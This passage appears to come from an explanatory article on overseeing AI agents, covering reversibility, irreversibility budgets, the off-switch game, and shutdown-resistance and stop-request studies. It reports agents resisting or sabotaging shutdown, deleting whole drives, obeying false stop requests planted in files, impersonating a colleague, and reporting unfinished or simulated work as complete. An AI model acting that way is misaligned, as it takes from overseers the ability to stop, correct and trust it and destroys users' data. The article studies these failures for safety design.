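On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The agent should have targeted the cache folder, but it targeted the top level of drive D and deleted the contents of an entire partition, a section of a disk that the computer treats as a separate drive. Notebookcheck reports that only the current project folder survived. It also describes a "turbo mode" in which Antigravity acts without asking, and implies that the user had it on.

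A stop button would have helped little, because a single command did all the damage and the user had no reason to expect it. The user could only try to undo the deletion, but the command had bypassed the recycle bin and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Most of the files were already backed up on another drive, according to Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025). Those copies survived because the command named a different drive. If the agent could also write to the backup drive, a different mistake could have destroyed them too.

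### Making actions reversible

Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what an agent is permitted to do, and that designers can't add it to the interface afterwards. An undo button works only if the original action left something to restore. Someone therefore has to decide, before the agent starts, which version of each action it may use.

Backups protect against deletion if the agent's credentials cannot change or delete them. They restore only what existed at the time of the backup, so a company with nightly backups can lose up to a day's work. They are also of little use if nobody has checked that they can be restored.

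With staged deletion, the agent can move files to a holding area but cannot empty it. A separate program, with its own credentials, permanently deletes them after perhaps 30 days. This fails if the agent can also open a terminal and use the ordinary delete command, as the agents did in the Antigravity and Cowork cases. Staged deletion also takes storage space, and it can conflict with a customer's request that a company promptly erase their personal data.

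Some actions cannot be undone. A company can't make 45,000 customer records private again once an outsider has seen them, and an apology does not unsend an insulting email. The agent can instead place such an action in an outbox that the overseer can see, and the system carries it out ten minutes later. Until then, the overseer can cancel the action by removing it from the outbox. The delay helps only if someone checks the outbox, and some work, such as trading or answering emergency calls, cannot wait.

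The people harmed may have no access to these protections. In one case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member, who had no connection to the agent or its user, from a waiting list as a test. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The Singapore Consensus assigns the duty to reverse an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it acts, which may be the organisation using the agent, the platform or both. This rule fits the PocketOS case, where only the cloud host could recover the data. It is harder to apply to the gym, which never agreed to take part in the test.

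### An irreversibility budget

Even an agent with careful permissions will need to take some actions that are hard to undo. Sahoo's irreversibility budget, which scores each action from 0 to 1, would limit their total. The agent must pause when

**sum of the scores of all actions so far ≥ limit**

The table applies this to an invented office agent with a limit of 2.

| Action | Score | Running total |
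|---|---|---|
| Archives 20 emails | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Moves 10 files to a holding folder | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sends two emails to clients | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Permanently deletes a shared calendar | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The agent pauses at 2.5, but if the total counts only completed actions, the calendar is already gone. A safer version would add the next action's score before running it, so the agent would stop at 1.7 and ask about the calendar. With this change and a limit of 1, every completely irreversible action would need consent. Sahoo's agents must also present their planned actions with the expected total, which gives the commander some warning unless the plan changes.

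An agent could get around its budget by dividing the work among several other agents, so Sahoo adds a shared limit for the group. In his scenario, eight drones have individual limits of 5, or 40 in all, but the group's limit is 25. If all the drones used up their budgets at the same rate, the group would have to pause when each reached about 3.1.

The budget depends on accurate scores, and the two deletion cases show how easily the scores could be wrong. If each email that Yue's agent moved to the trash had scored 0.01, a limit of 1 would have stopped the agent after 100 emails. But if one command had cleared the whole inbox and counted as a single action with the same score, the total would hardly have changed. In the Antigravity case, deleting a cache folder should score near 0, because the software can recreate the files, while deleting the contents of a drive should score 1. Both deletions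 use the same command, so whoever assigns the scores has to consider the target as well as the command.

Adding up scores can also produce the wrong total when actions depend on one another. Deleting a database might score 0.2 if there is a backup, and deleting the backup might score 0.2 if the database still exists. Together they score 0.4, although the data is permanently lost. The total can also be too high, as when an agent makes a hundred small changes that anyone could undo, reaches its limit and interrupts the overseer unnecessarily. Too many of these interruptions would bring back the approval fatigue that the budget might otherwise reduce.

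Nobody appears to have tested the budget with real agents. Sahoo illustrates it with an invented surveillance mission, in which the budget never runs out. At the lowest point, 71% remains, so a drone with a limit of 5 has used 1.45. The system then freezes the budgets and allows only reversible actions, but only because a different measure of control has fallen too low. A first test could replay records of past incidents, using scores that several people had assigned independently. It would show whether the agent would have paused before the damage, how often it would have paused unnecessarily, and how much the scorers disagreed.

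## Will the agent accept a correction or a shutdown?

Summer Yue's stop messages probably failed because the software passed them to the model as ordinary text, a problem that a better stop button would have fixed. But an agent can also understand a stop request and carry on working.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent with no survival instinct can still have a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose it scores 1 point for finishing a report and 0 otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down first. Disabling the off switch raises its expected score from 0.8 points to 1. The same is true if the task is booking a flight or sorting a mailbox. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point with the phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", cited in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

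The calculation shows that an AI system can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, which others had disputed. This holds only for an agent that always picks the highest-scoring option and whose score depends only on the task. Agents built on language models don't clearly fit that description, and may stop simply because someone tells them to. The argument shows where a reason to resist could come from, but not how often agents will act on it.

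*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". This covers changes to the system's goals as well as shutdown. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than a full specification of human values, since it requires only that people can still correct or stop a system that goes wrong.

Soares and colleagues studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. When someone presses the button, the agent and any new programs it creates should shut down. The agent should have no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. The last condition rules out the obvious fix of rewarding the agent for shutting down. If shutdown earned 2 points and the report earned 1, the agent would have a reason to provoke someone into pressing the button. None of the proposals that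 Soares and colleagues examined met all their conditions. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when an agent would have an incentive to keep its off switch working. In their game, the agent tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what she wants. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either approve it or switch the agent off.

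Suppose the agent is considering deleting an old project. There is a 70% chance that the human wants it deleted, in which case the deletion is worth 10 points to her, and a 30% chance that she still needs it, in which case the deletion is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

**acting at once = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1**

**deferring to a perfect overseer = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7**

A perfect overseer blocks the deletion exactly when it would do harm, so deferring to her gains 6 points. An imperfect overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad.

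**deferring = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e**

Deferring is better than acting if 7 − 13e is greater than 1, so e must be below 6/13, or about 0.46. The agent therefore does better by deferring even when the overseer is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Real overseers are often much worse at one kind of decision than the other. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the overseer in this example approved that share of harmful deletions and every good one, deferring to her would still be worth 1.8 points (7 − 0.3 × 0.864 × 20). The agent would do better to act alone only if she also refused more than about 12% of the good deletions.

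The result depends mainly on how uncertain the agent is about what the human wants. In the table, the payoffs stay the same but the agent is more confident.

| Chance that she wants the deletion | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | Never better |

An agent that is certain which action is best expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and to lose by deferring to one who makes mistakes. Refusing to defer isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a confident agent can also be mistaken, and it would then see little reason to accept the correction it needs.

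An agent with too much uncertainty would hold back even when its principal's wishes were fairly clear, so designers can't simply make agents as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the agent less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the designer's task as finding a fine balance between an agent that resists correction and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

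The game also assumes that the agent shares the human's interests, that asking her has no drawback, and that there is only one decision. Her choice is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

The uncertainty must also cover whatever people would want to correct. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an agent that fills the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The agent is unsure which colour that is, but people would want to correct its goal of making paperclips.

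### When the agent and the overseer know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

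| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code, without saying which type it is. On version 1.0, the human should refuse, because the average payoff is −1. On version 2.0, she should approve, because the average is 2. Each version is equally likely, so the overall expected payoff is 1.

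The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human would otherwise refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it works. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, so even an agent that wants the best for a perfectly rational human has a reason to bypass her.

The reason disappears if the agent can tell her the code type. She then approves only the two combinations that work, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed. If the human can instead tell the agent everything she has observed, the agent never needs to defer. Good information can therefore give the agent a reason to leave decisions to the overseer, as well as helping her make them.

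Giving the overseer only some of the missing information can have the opposite effect. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the agent's best policy is always to ask, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, its best policy is to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, which yields 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always asking. Asking about only one type reveals which type the agent has, and seeing the full version number lets her use that information.

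These examples prove that such effects are possible, but not that they are common. Bypassing the human also leaves her better off by the game's scoring. Garber and colleagues find this worrying mainly because a score may leave out things people care about, possibly including having the final say.

### The dispute over shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would allow a shutdown in the middle of a task. The models worked through a series of maths problems and were told partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after a warning to comply.

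Critics blamed the resistance on ambiguous instructions, so Palisade made them stricter. In one version, it told models they must allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell in most models but did not disappear, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. In xAI's Grok 4, it rose from 93% to 97%.

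*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment that Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the model complied in 1,000 runs of each version of the experiment.

| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
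| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |

The 7% covers only the shutdowns that Gemini complied with immediately. The team counted any other response as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the other 93% were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clearest instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. All three models complied every time when the request came after they had finished the task.

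Google DeepMind attributes the models' behaviour to ambiguity about which instruction took priority, and concludes that the experiment is poor evidence of a survival drive. Gemini's results support this, especially since the threat of replacement made no difference. But Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, which resisted even when the instructions explicitly put shutdown first, so its resistance is hard to explain by ambiguity. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than its own when it tried both on its own set-up. An overseer can't assume that an instruction that seems clear to people will be clear enough to a model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that even the perfect scores don't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted once in 1,000 runs on average would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting.

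A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the models may have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, the clearer instructions left the reason to resist in place, and would not prevent other harmful shortcuts that nobody had thought to forbid. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing this particular task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation.

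Both sides explain the behaviour in terms of unfinished work rather than a "survival drive". Palisade favours the explanation that training taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions, although it says this needs more research. Under either explanation, the overseer has an agent that doesn't stop, but the remedy differs. Clearer instructions may be enough to fix an ambiguity but not a habit learned in training.

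The models may also have suspected a test. In 89% of the runs where Gemini received the warning and still failed to comply, its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. An agent that treats a shutdown message as part of a test may behave differently when it believes the request is real.

### Genuine and forged requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tested more recent models on more varied work. It cut off each record of an agent's work at ten different positions and inserted one of six kinds of request to stop. The records covered 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat. With seven models, this came to 63,000 tests.

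The agent could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether a trusted operator sent the request. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI and Google have since released.

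The researchers had earlier sent the same requests as plain text, without a signature or a named operator. They also hid 32 false stop requests in files and query results that each agent read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without | Obeyed a false request, without |
|---|---|---|---|
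| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests were unsigned, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones but obeyed only one false one, whereas Gemini nearly always stopped for both kinds. Outsiders can easily sabotage an agent that stops for anyone, but an agent that distrusts unsigned text may ignore its own overseer. The source matters because, as the off-switch game shows, a stop request is a reason to stop only if it reflects what the principal wants, and a stranger's request is no evidence of that.

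Persuasive wording can't replace a signature, because an attacker can copy it. Among the unsigned requests, agents were least likely to ignore the one worded as an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, and the researchers used the same wording for the false requests.

The signature check may not explain all of the improvement, because the instructions that came with it also named the trusted operator, and each request included a reminder that the agent could run the check. The agent also did not always stop after confirming that a request was genuine. Such cases made up 61% of the failures in SWE-chat. Some of these failures may be harmless mistakes, because in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

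Agents that gave a reason often said that the request looked suspicious, the task came first or they had nearly finished. Some models' behaviour also depended on when the request came. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a record to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9% on Terminal-Bench, largely because it questioned fewer of the later requests. A developer who tests a stop request only at the start of a task could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often the model fails later.

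The gap between Grok 4's 97% and Grok 4.6's low rates doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved, because the experiments measured different things. The models Palisade tested could interfere with the shutdown mechanism, whereas Biyani and colleagues recorded only how an agent responded to a request. As they point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. Their tests also cover only software work and goals that someone gave the agent, so they can't detect resistance that comes from goals it acquired in training.

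### Building agents that accept being stopped

Some researchers try to change what an agent aims for, so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training agents to be neutral about how long they run. A neutral agent tries to do well in whatever time it has, but never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely. In the report-writing example, it would not give up even a small part of its score to disable the switch. As stated, this condition would still allow the agent to avoid shutdown if it gave up nothing by doing so, although most interference would take at least some effort.

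*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes rewriting a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates. In one experiment, models had to write code that passed a set of tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. They cheated about 90% of the time, and the monitor nearly always caught them. Telling a model that its goal was the rewritten version prevented it from trying to avoid the shutdown. The experiment was small and relied on describing the new goal to the model in words. An agent that accepts shutdown can also still misbehave, so an overseer has to detect the misconduct and shut the agent down.

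### Corrections that barely change anything

An agent can also acknowledge a correction and carry on much as before. Sahoo calls this "correction absorption" and says it happens because a capable planner can fit a correction into its existing plan when it replans. Kimi K3 did something similar in one of Biyani and colleagues' tests. When told to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix".

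Sahoo proposes measuring how much difference a correction makes:

**correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour**

Suppose a sales agent sends 50 emails a day and its manager tells it to send only 10. It replies "Understood" and sends 42. The manager wanted 40 fewer emails and got 8 fewer, so the ratio of actual to requested change is 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. If she reads the reply but doesn't check the outbox, she'll think the correction worked.

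Before deployment, Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as calling off a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. In his invented drone mission, an adversary plants false sensor data about a target, and the commander orders the drones to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.4, below both minimums.

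The ratio can mislead if testers measure behaviour poorly. If the sales agent cuts its emails to 10 but sends 40 text messages instead, counting only emails gives a perfect 1 even though customers receive as many messages as before. Sahoo also defines the change in behaviour as a distance, regardless of direction, so an agent that responded by sending 90 emails, 40 more than before, would also score 1. Testers would need to count only changes in the intended direction and subtract any change that would have happened without the correction. Sahoo lists finding a standard way to describe behaviour among the problems still to solve.

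The ratio also depends on how soon after a correction it is measured. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, reminders of the task's limits lost much of their effect within a few turns. The ratio could therefore be high right after a correction even if the agent soon returns to its old plan.

Sahoo suggests using "control probes" to keep checking during a mission whether the agent accepts corrections. These are small, harmless corrections that the agent can't distinguish from routine commands. For example, a commander might ask a drone to turn a secondary sensor slightly and see whether it does. Sahoo expects an agent to start ignoring minor corrections before major ones, but offers no evidence for this. A drone could also plausibly keep obeying minor corrections after it starts ignoring major ones, because turning a secondary sensor barely interferes with its plan, while abandoning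 a target means giving the plan up.

In the drone scenario, the drone that held on to the target had collected the most false evidence. It appeared to have information the commander lacked, and in that situation Garber and colleagues' agent does better by not asking. But their agent's information is accurate, and an agent working from planted data can't tell that the data is false. Sahoo would have the agent present the conflicting evidence, ask for guidance, and defer if the commander overrules it, unless deferring would break a built-in safety limit. The commander could also reset the disputed beliefs and have the agent rebuild them from approved sources. These measures protect against a deceived agent, but they also make the agent follow the mistakes of a deceived commander.

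## At which step of the decision process does each failure arise?

Overseers and agents both go through Boyd's cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, so a deceived commander can go wrong in the same way as a deceived drone. Each cycle provides input to the other, because the overseer observes what the agent does or reports and the agent observes what the overseer tells it.

The agent's cycle and the overseer's usually run at different speeds. If the agent takes five seconds per cycle and the overseer takes five minutes, the agent has completed 60 cycles between her observation and her action. Barrett and colleagues note that an overseer who can't react in time has to predict what the system will do next, and that people may predict a fast, complex system poorly.

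### How a fault passes from one cycle to the other

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to find weak points between paired cycles while a system is still being designed. An analyst draws both cycles in one diagram and marks every point where information or a command passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks whether the machine gives the same answer to the same input, whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, whether performance collapses near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for, and whether the person uses the answer as the designers intended. The analyst then traces each possible fault back to its causes and forward to its effects.

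The example is an invented air traffic control system, prompted by a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it earlier. In the invented system, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and an AI system each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence, and the controller then chooses between her own plan and the AI's recommendation.

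If a controller often can't make sense of the AI's recommendations, she may start ignoring them, including ones that would have helped. Or she may follow a recommendation she doesn't understand. Larwood and colleagues trace her confusion to two possible causes. The data may lie at the edge of what the system can handle, or the recommended sequence may keep changing in response to tiny changes in the data. A fault in how the machine interprets data thus affects what the controller observes, which can then lead her to a bad decision. Someone who looked only at her decision might send her for retraining, when the better remedy could be software that ignores small fluctuations.

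The example demonstrates the method but doesn't test it on a real system. The AI also only gives advice, so its faults can affect an aircraft only through the controller's decision. If an agent could change the landing sequence itself, it would act first and the controller would see the result afterwards.

### The overseer as a controller

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works in the opposite direction, from a loss that people want to prevent back to the ways it could happen. The method comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its beliefs about how the process works and what state it is in.

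When a person oversees an agent, the person is the controller, and the controlled process is the agent and whatever it acts on. A stop command is a control action, and a log is feedback. In the Replit case, Lemkin's process model was wrong about the rollback because the agent, part of the controlled process, had given him false feedback.

STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. Barrett and colleagues apply them to a fictional intelligence agency whose autonomous agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags bomb threats. Human controllers check samples of its work and can adjust the agent or take it out of service. The last column gives examples from other settings.

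| What the overseer does | Chat-monitoring agent | Other example |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not intervene when necessary** | Leaves a failing agent in service | OpenAI continues an evaluation after its monitoring detects agents scanning for ways into other systems |
| **Intervenes wrongly** | Updates a working agent and introduces errors | An overseer stops an agent halfway through a password change and takes a website offline |
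| **Intervenes at the wrong time** | Takes the agent out of service too late | PocketOS's founder alerts Railway within ten minutes, after a nine-second deletion |
| **Intervenes for the wrong duration** | Takes the agent out of service, then wrongly decides it is safe and reinstates it | An overseer suspends an agent for an hour, and it then resumes the same harmful task |

A prompt intervention that the agent obeys can still do harm. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the overseer tells the agent to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent learns that this would swamp the human analysts with false alarms, so it stops. The overseer, whose process model leaves out the analysts' workload, notices the omission and forces the agent to comply, which makes the analysts more likely to miss a real threat.

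An overseer can also give the right command at the right time without effect, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw. STPA treats such cases separately, as control actions that the process doesn't carry out or carries out badly. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the overseer chose well and whether the command took effect.

Barrett and colleagues cover only the simple case where people directly oversee one system while it operates. They leave out interactions between several agents and say their list of causes is incomplete. STPA also can't show how often these failures happen.

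### A worked case: freeing cloud storage

The following invented case contains all four failures. An architecture firm has almost run out of cloud storage, and its office manager asks an agent to deal with it.

**Delegation.** At 9:00 she writes, "Free up 500 GB. You can delete old exports, but leave the client projects alone." Exports are copies of drawings that the firm saves to send to others. She gives the agent the firm's administrator account, which can open every folder and empty the trash.

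**Interpretation.** The user says "old exports" and means old drafts, but the agent takes the phrase to mean any export that nobody has opened for a year, including approved drawings the firm has to keep.

**Planning.** The old exports total only 380 GB. The agent finds another 120 GB of images in a client project, assumes they are duplicates and adds them to its list. Files in the trash still count towards the storage limit, so the agent also plans to empty the trash. It writes this plan in its log at 9:05 and spends the next 15 minutes listing files.

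**Execution.** At 9:20 the agent starts moving the files to the trash. At 9:26 it empties the trash.

**Reporting.** At 9:27 it reports: "Freed 500 GB by removing old exports." The report mentions neither the client's images nor the trash.

**Human review.** At 17:00 the manager looks at the storage meter, sees 500 GB free and closes the task.

**Recovery.** On day 20, an architect looks for the client's images and finds them gone. Some were not duplicates. The storage provider can restore files for only 14 days after the trash is emptied, so the firm has permanently lost the images and the approved drawings.

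| Failure | Earliest step at which it can arise | First step at which it is visible | Last step at which intervention still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised action:** the agent deletes the client's images | Delegation: the account can open client folders | Planning: the log lists the client folder | Execution, to prevent it; recovery by day 14, to undo it |
| **Unintended action:** the agent deletes approved drawings | Interpretation: the agent misreads "old exports" | Planning: the list of files includes them | Execution, to prevent it; recovery by day 14, to undo it |
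| **Awareness failure:** the manager doesn't know what the agent deleted | Execution: she gets no notice of the deletions | Reporting: the report and the log disagree | Human review, if she reads the log by day 14 |
| **Loss of control:** nobody can restore the files | Delegation: the account can empty the trash | Planning: the log says the agent will empty it | Recovery, if the firm contacts the provider by day 14 |

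The unauthorised action and the loss of control both start with the administrator account. An account that could neither open client projects nor empty the trash would have prevented both failures. It would also have left the job unfinished, with 380 GB of files in the trash still counting towards the limit. The manager would have had to empty the trash herself, which would have given her a reason to check its contents.

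The plan was the best place to catch the problem. Three of the four failures appeared in the log between 9:05 and 9:20, before the agent had deleted anything. A checkpoint at that stage could have saved all the files if the manager had seen the folder names and someone had recognised the approved drawings. A request at 9:27 to confirm the result would have been much less useful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* says that a checkpoint placed after the consequential change "records consent too late".

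The manager's review, on the other hand, came early enough, with almost two weeks left to recover the files. But she checked the storage meter, which showed only that the agent had freed the space. She failed to intervene because she believed the client projects were untouched, which in STPA's terms is an incorrect process model. By day 20 she knew what had happened, but no control action could recover the files.

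### Where errors enter in recorded runs

The storage agent's mistakes were visible before they did any damage, but in recorded runs it has often been too late to recover by the time anything looked wrong.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, analysed 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people then checked each run independently. The median run lasted 27 steps. The researchers marked three points in each run, which roughly match the last three columns of the table above:

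- The agent made the error that decided the outcome at a median of step 7.
- It reached the point after which it never recovered at around step 12.
- The first outward sign of failure appeared at around step 16.

The median gap between the error and the point of no return within a single run was only one step, so an overseer typically has less time to intervene than the five steps found by subtracting 7 from 12. About 39% of runs left no steps between the two, whereas 239 runs left more than ten. A person might also have rescued some runs after the point of no return, since the data show only that the agent itself didn't recover.

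In one run, the agent's command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the right place and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23.

Whether a problem is visible also depends on what the observer knows. Zhao and colleagues had a separate AI model read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each had already passed the point of no return. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed it when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point. An overseer who doesn't know what the task requires may therefore miss a failure even while watching every step.

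In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked which safeguards could have caught such errors. Their November study examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on answering questions. In each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure.

Most faults arose while an agent was carrying out a step (34 runs) or deciding what to do (24). Another 13 arose as the system took on the task, usually because a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task. Ten arose in handling the result of a step, nine in checking the work, and five in recovering or finishing. In the main collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault arose 18% of the way through the run. The failure typically surfaced after a further 67% of the run.

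In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The table shows the share of runs in which each safeguard would have applied to the fault, and the number of runs in which it was the most direct remedy. The table omits some less relevant safeguards.

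| Safeguard | Would have reached the fault | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored** | 74% | 11 runs |
| **Task requirements and limits fixed at the start** | 67% | 17 runs |
| **Checking beliefs against the environment before acting** | 43% | 17 runs |
| **A rule that ends or escalates a stalled run** | 40% | 14 runs |
| **Recording the source of every stored fact** | 38% | 20 runs |
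| **Human review** | 33% | 0 runs |

Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Restarting an agent without changing its instructions is therefore often a poor fix.

The researchers also describe an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed him as Alex, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on changing accounts would have prevented the renaming, a check of the recipient would have prevented the misdirected message, and a rule about stalled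 runs would have prevented the long wait. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

These results support checking early and using evidence that the agent overlooked, but the study has serious limits. Claude labelled the runs, and people haven't yet checked its labels. The researchers also judged from the record whether a safeguard would have reached each fault, without rerunning the agents to see whether it worked. The tasks involved no people, which may help explain why human review was never identified as the most direct remedy. In 92 runs, the agents didn't touch any shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about reversing an agent's effects.

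Studying only failed runs also makes agents look worse at recovering than they are. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and none of the responses fully removed the error. But a run in which a response worked might have succeeded, and so been left out of the study. Zhao and colleagues looked at successful runs too and found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. The agent responded to at least one sign of trouble in 92% of successful runs, and did so before the point of no return in 37% of failed runs. Agents can use these signs, and doing so seems to separate many successes from failures, although easier tasks may also produce clearer signs.

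### The limits of blaming one step

The architecture firm would still have the client's images if the manager had used a narrower account, if the agent had asked about the client folder, or if the manager had read the log in time. Each of these failures could therefore be called the cause. *AUDITA* (2026) reports the same problem in groups of agents solving maths problems. One agent made an error, and another had a duty that would have prevented the bad outcome if carried out. Naming only the agent that erred left out a cause in almost every incident. The researchers introduced these faults deliberately, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. But Wang, Wen and colleagues also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs.

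*AUDITA* also separates causing a failure from being to blame for it. An agent can follow all its rules, reason consistently and still get a wrong answer. That agent caused the failure but isn't to blame by the paper's standard. The architecture firm might decide that the agent's misreading of "old exports" was a cause, and that the manager was responsible for explaining what she meant.

Steps also affect one another over time. After seeing 500 GB free, the manager may give the agent the same account next month and skip the review. Her confidence from the first run would then affect what happens in the next. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson's work, warn that controls often weaken while nothing is going wrong. Organisations become complacent, or their understanding of a changing system goes out of date, until an event exposes several weaknesses at once. An investigation that starts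 with the first error on the day of the accident would miss those earlier changes. Leveson recommends auditing controls regularly and reviewing them whenever the system changes.

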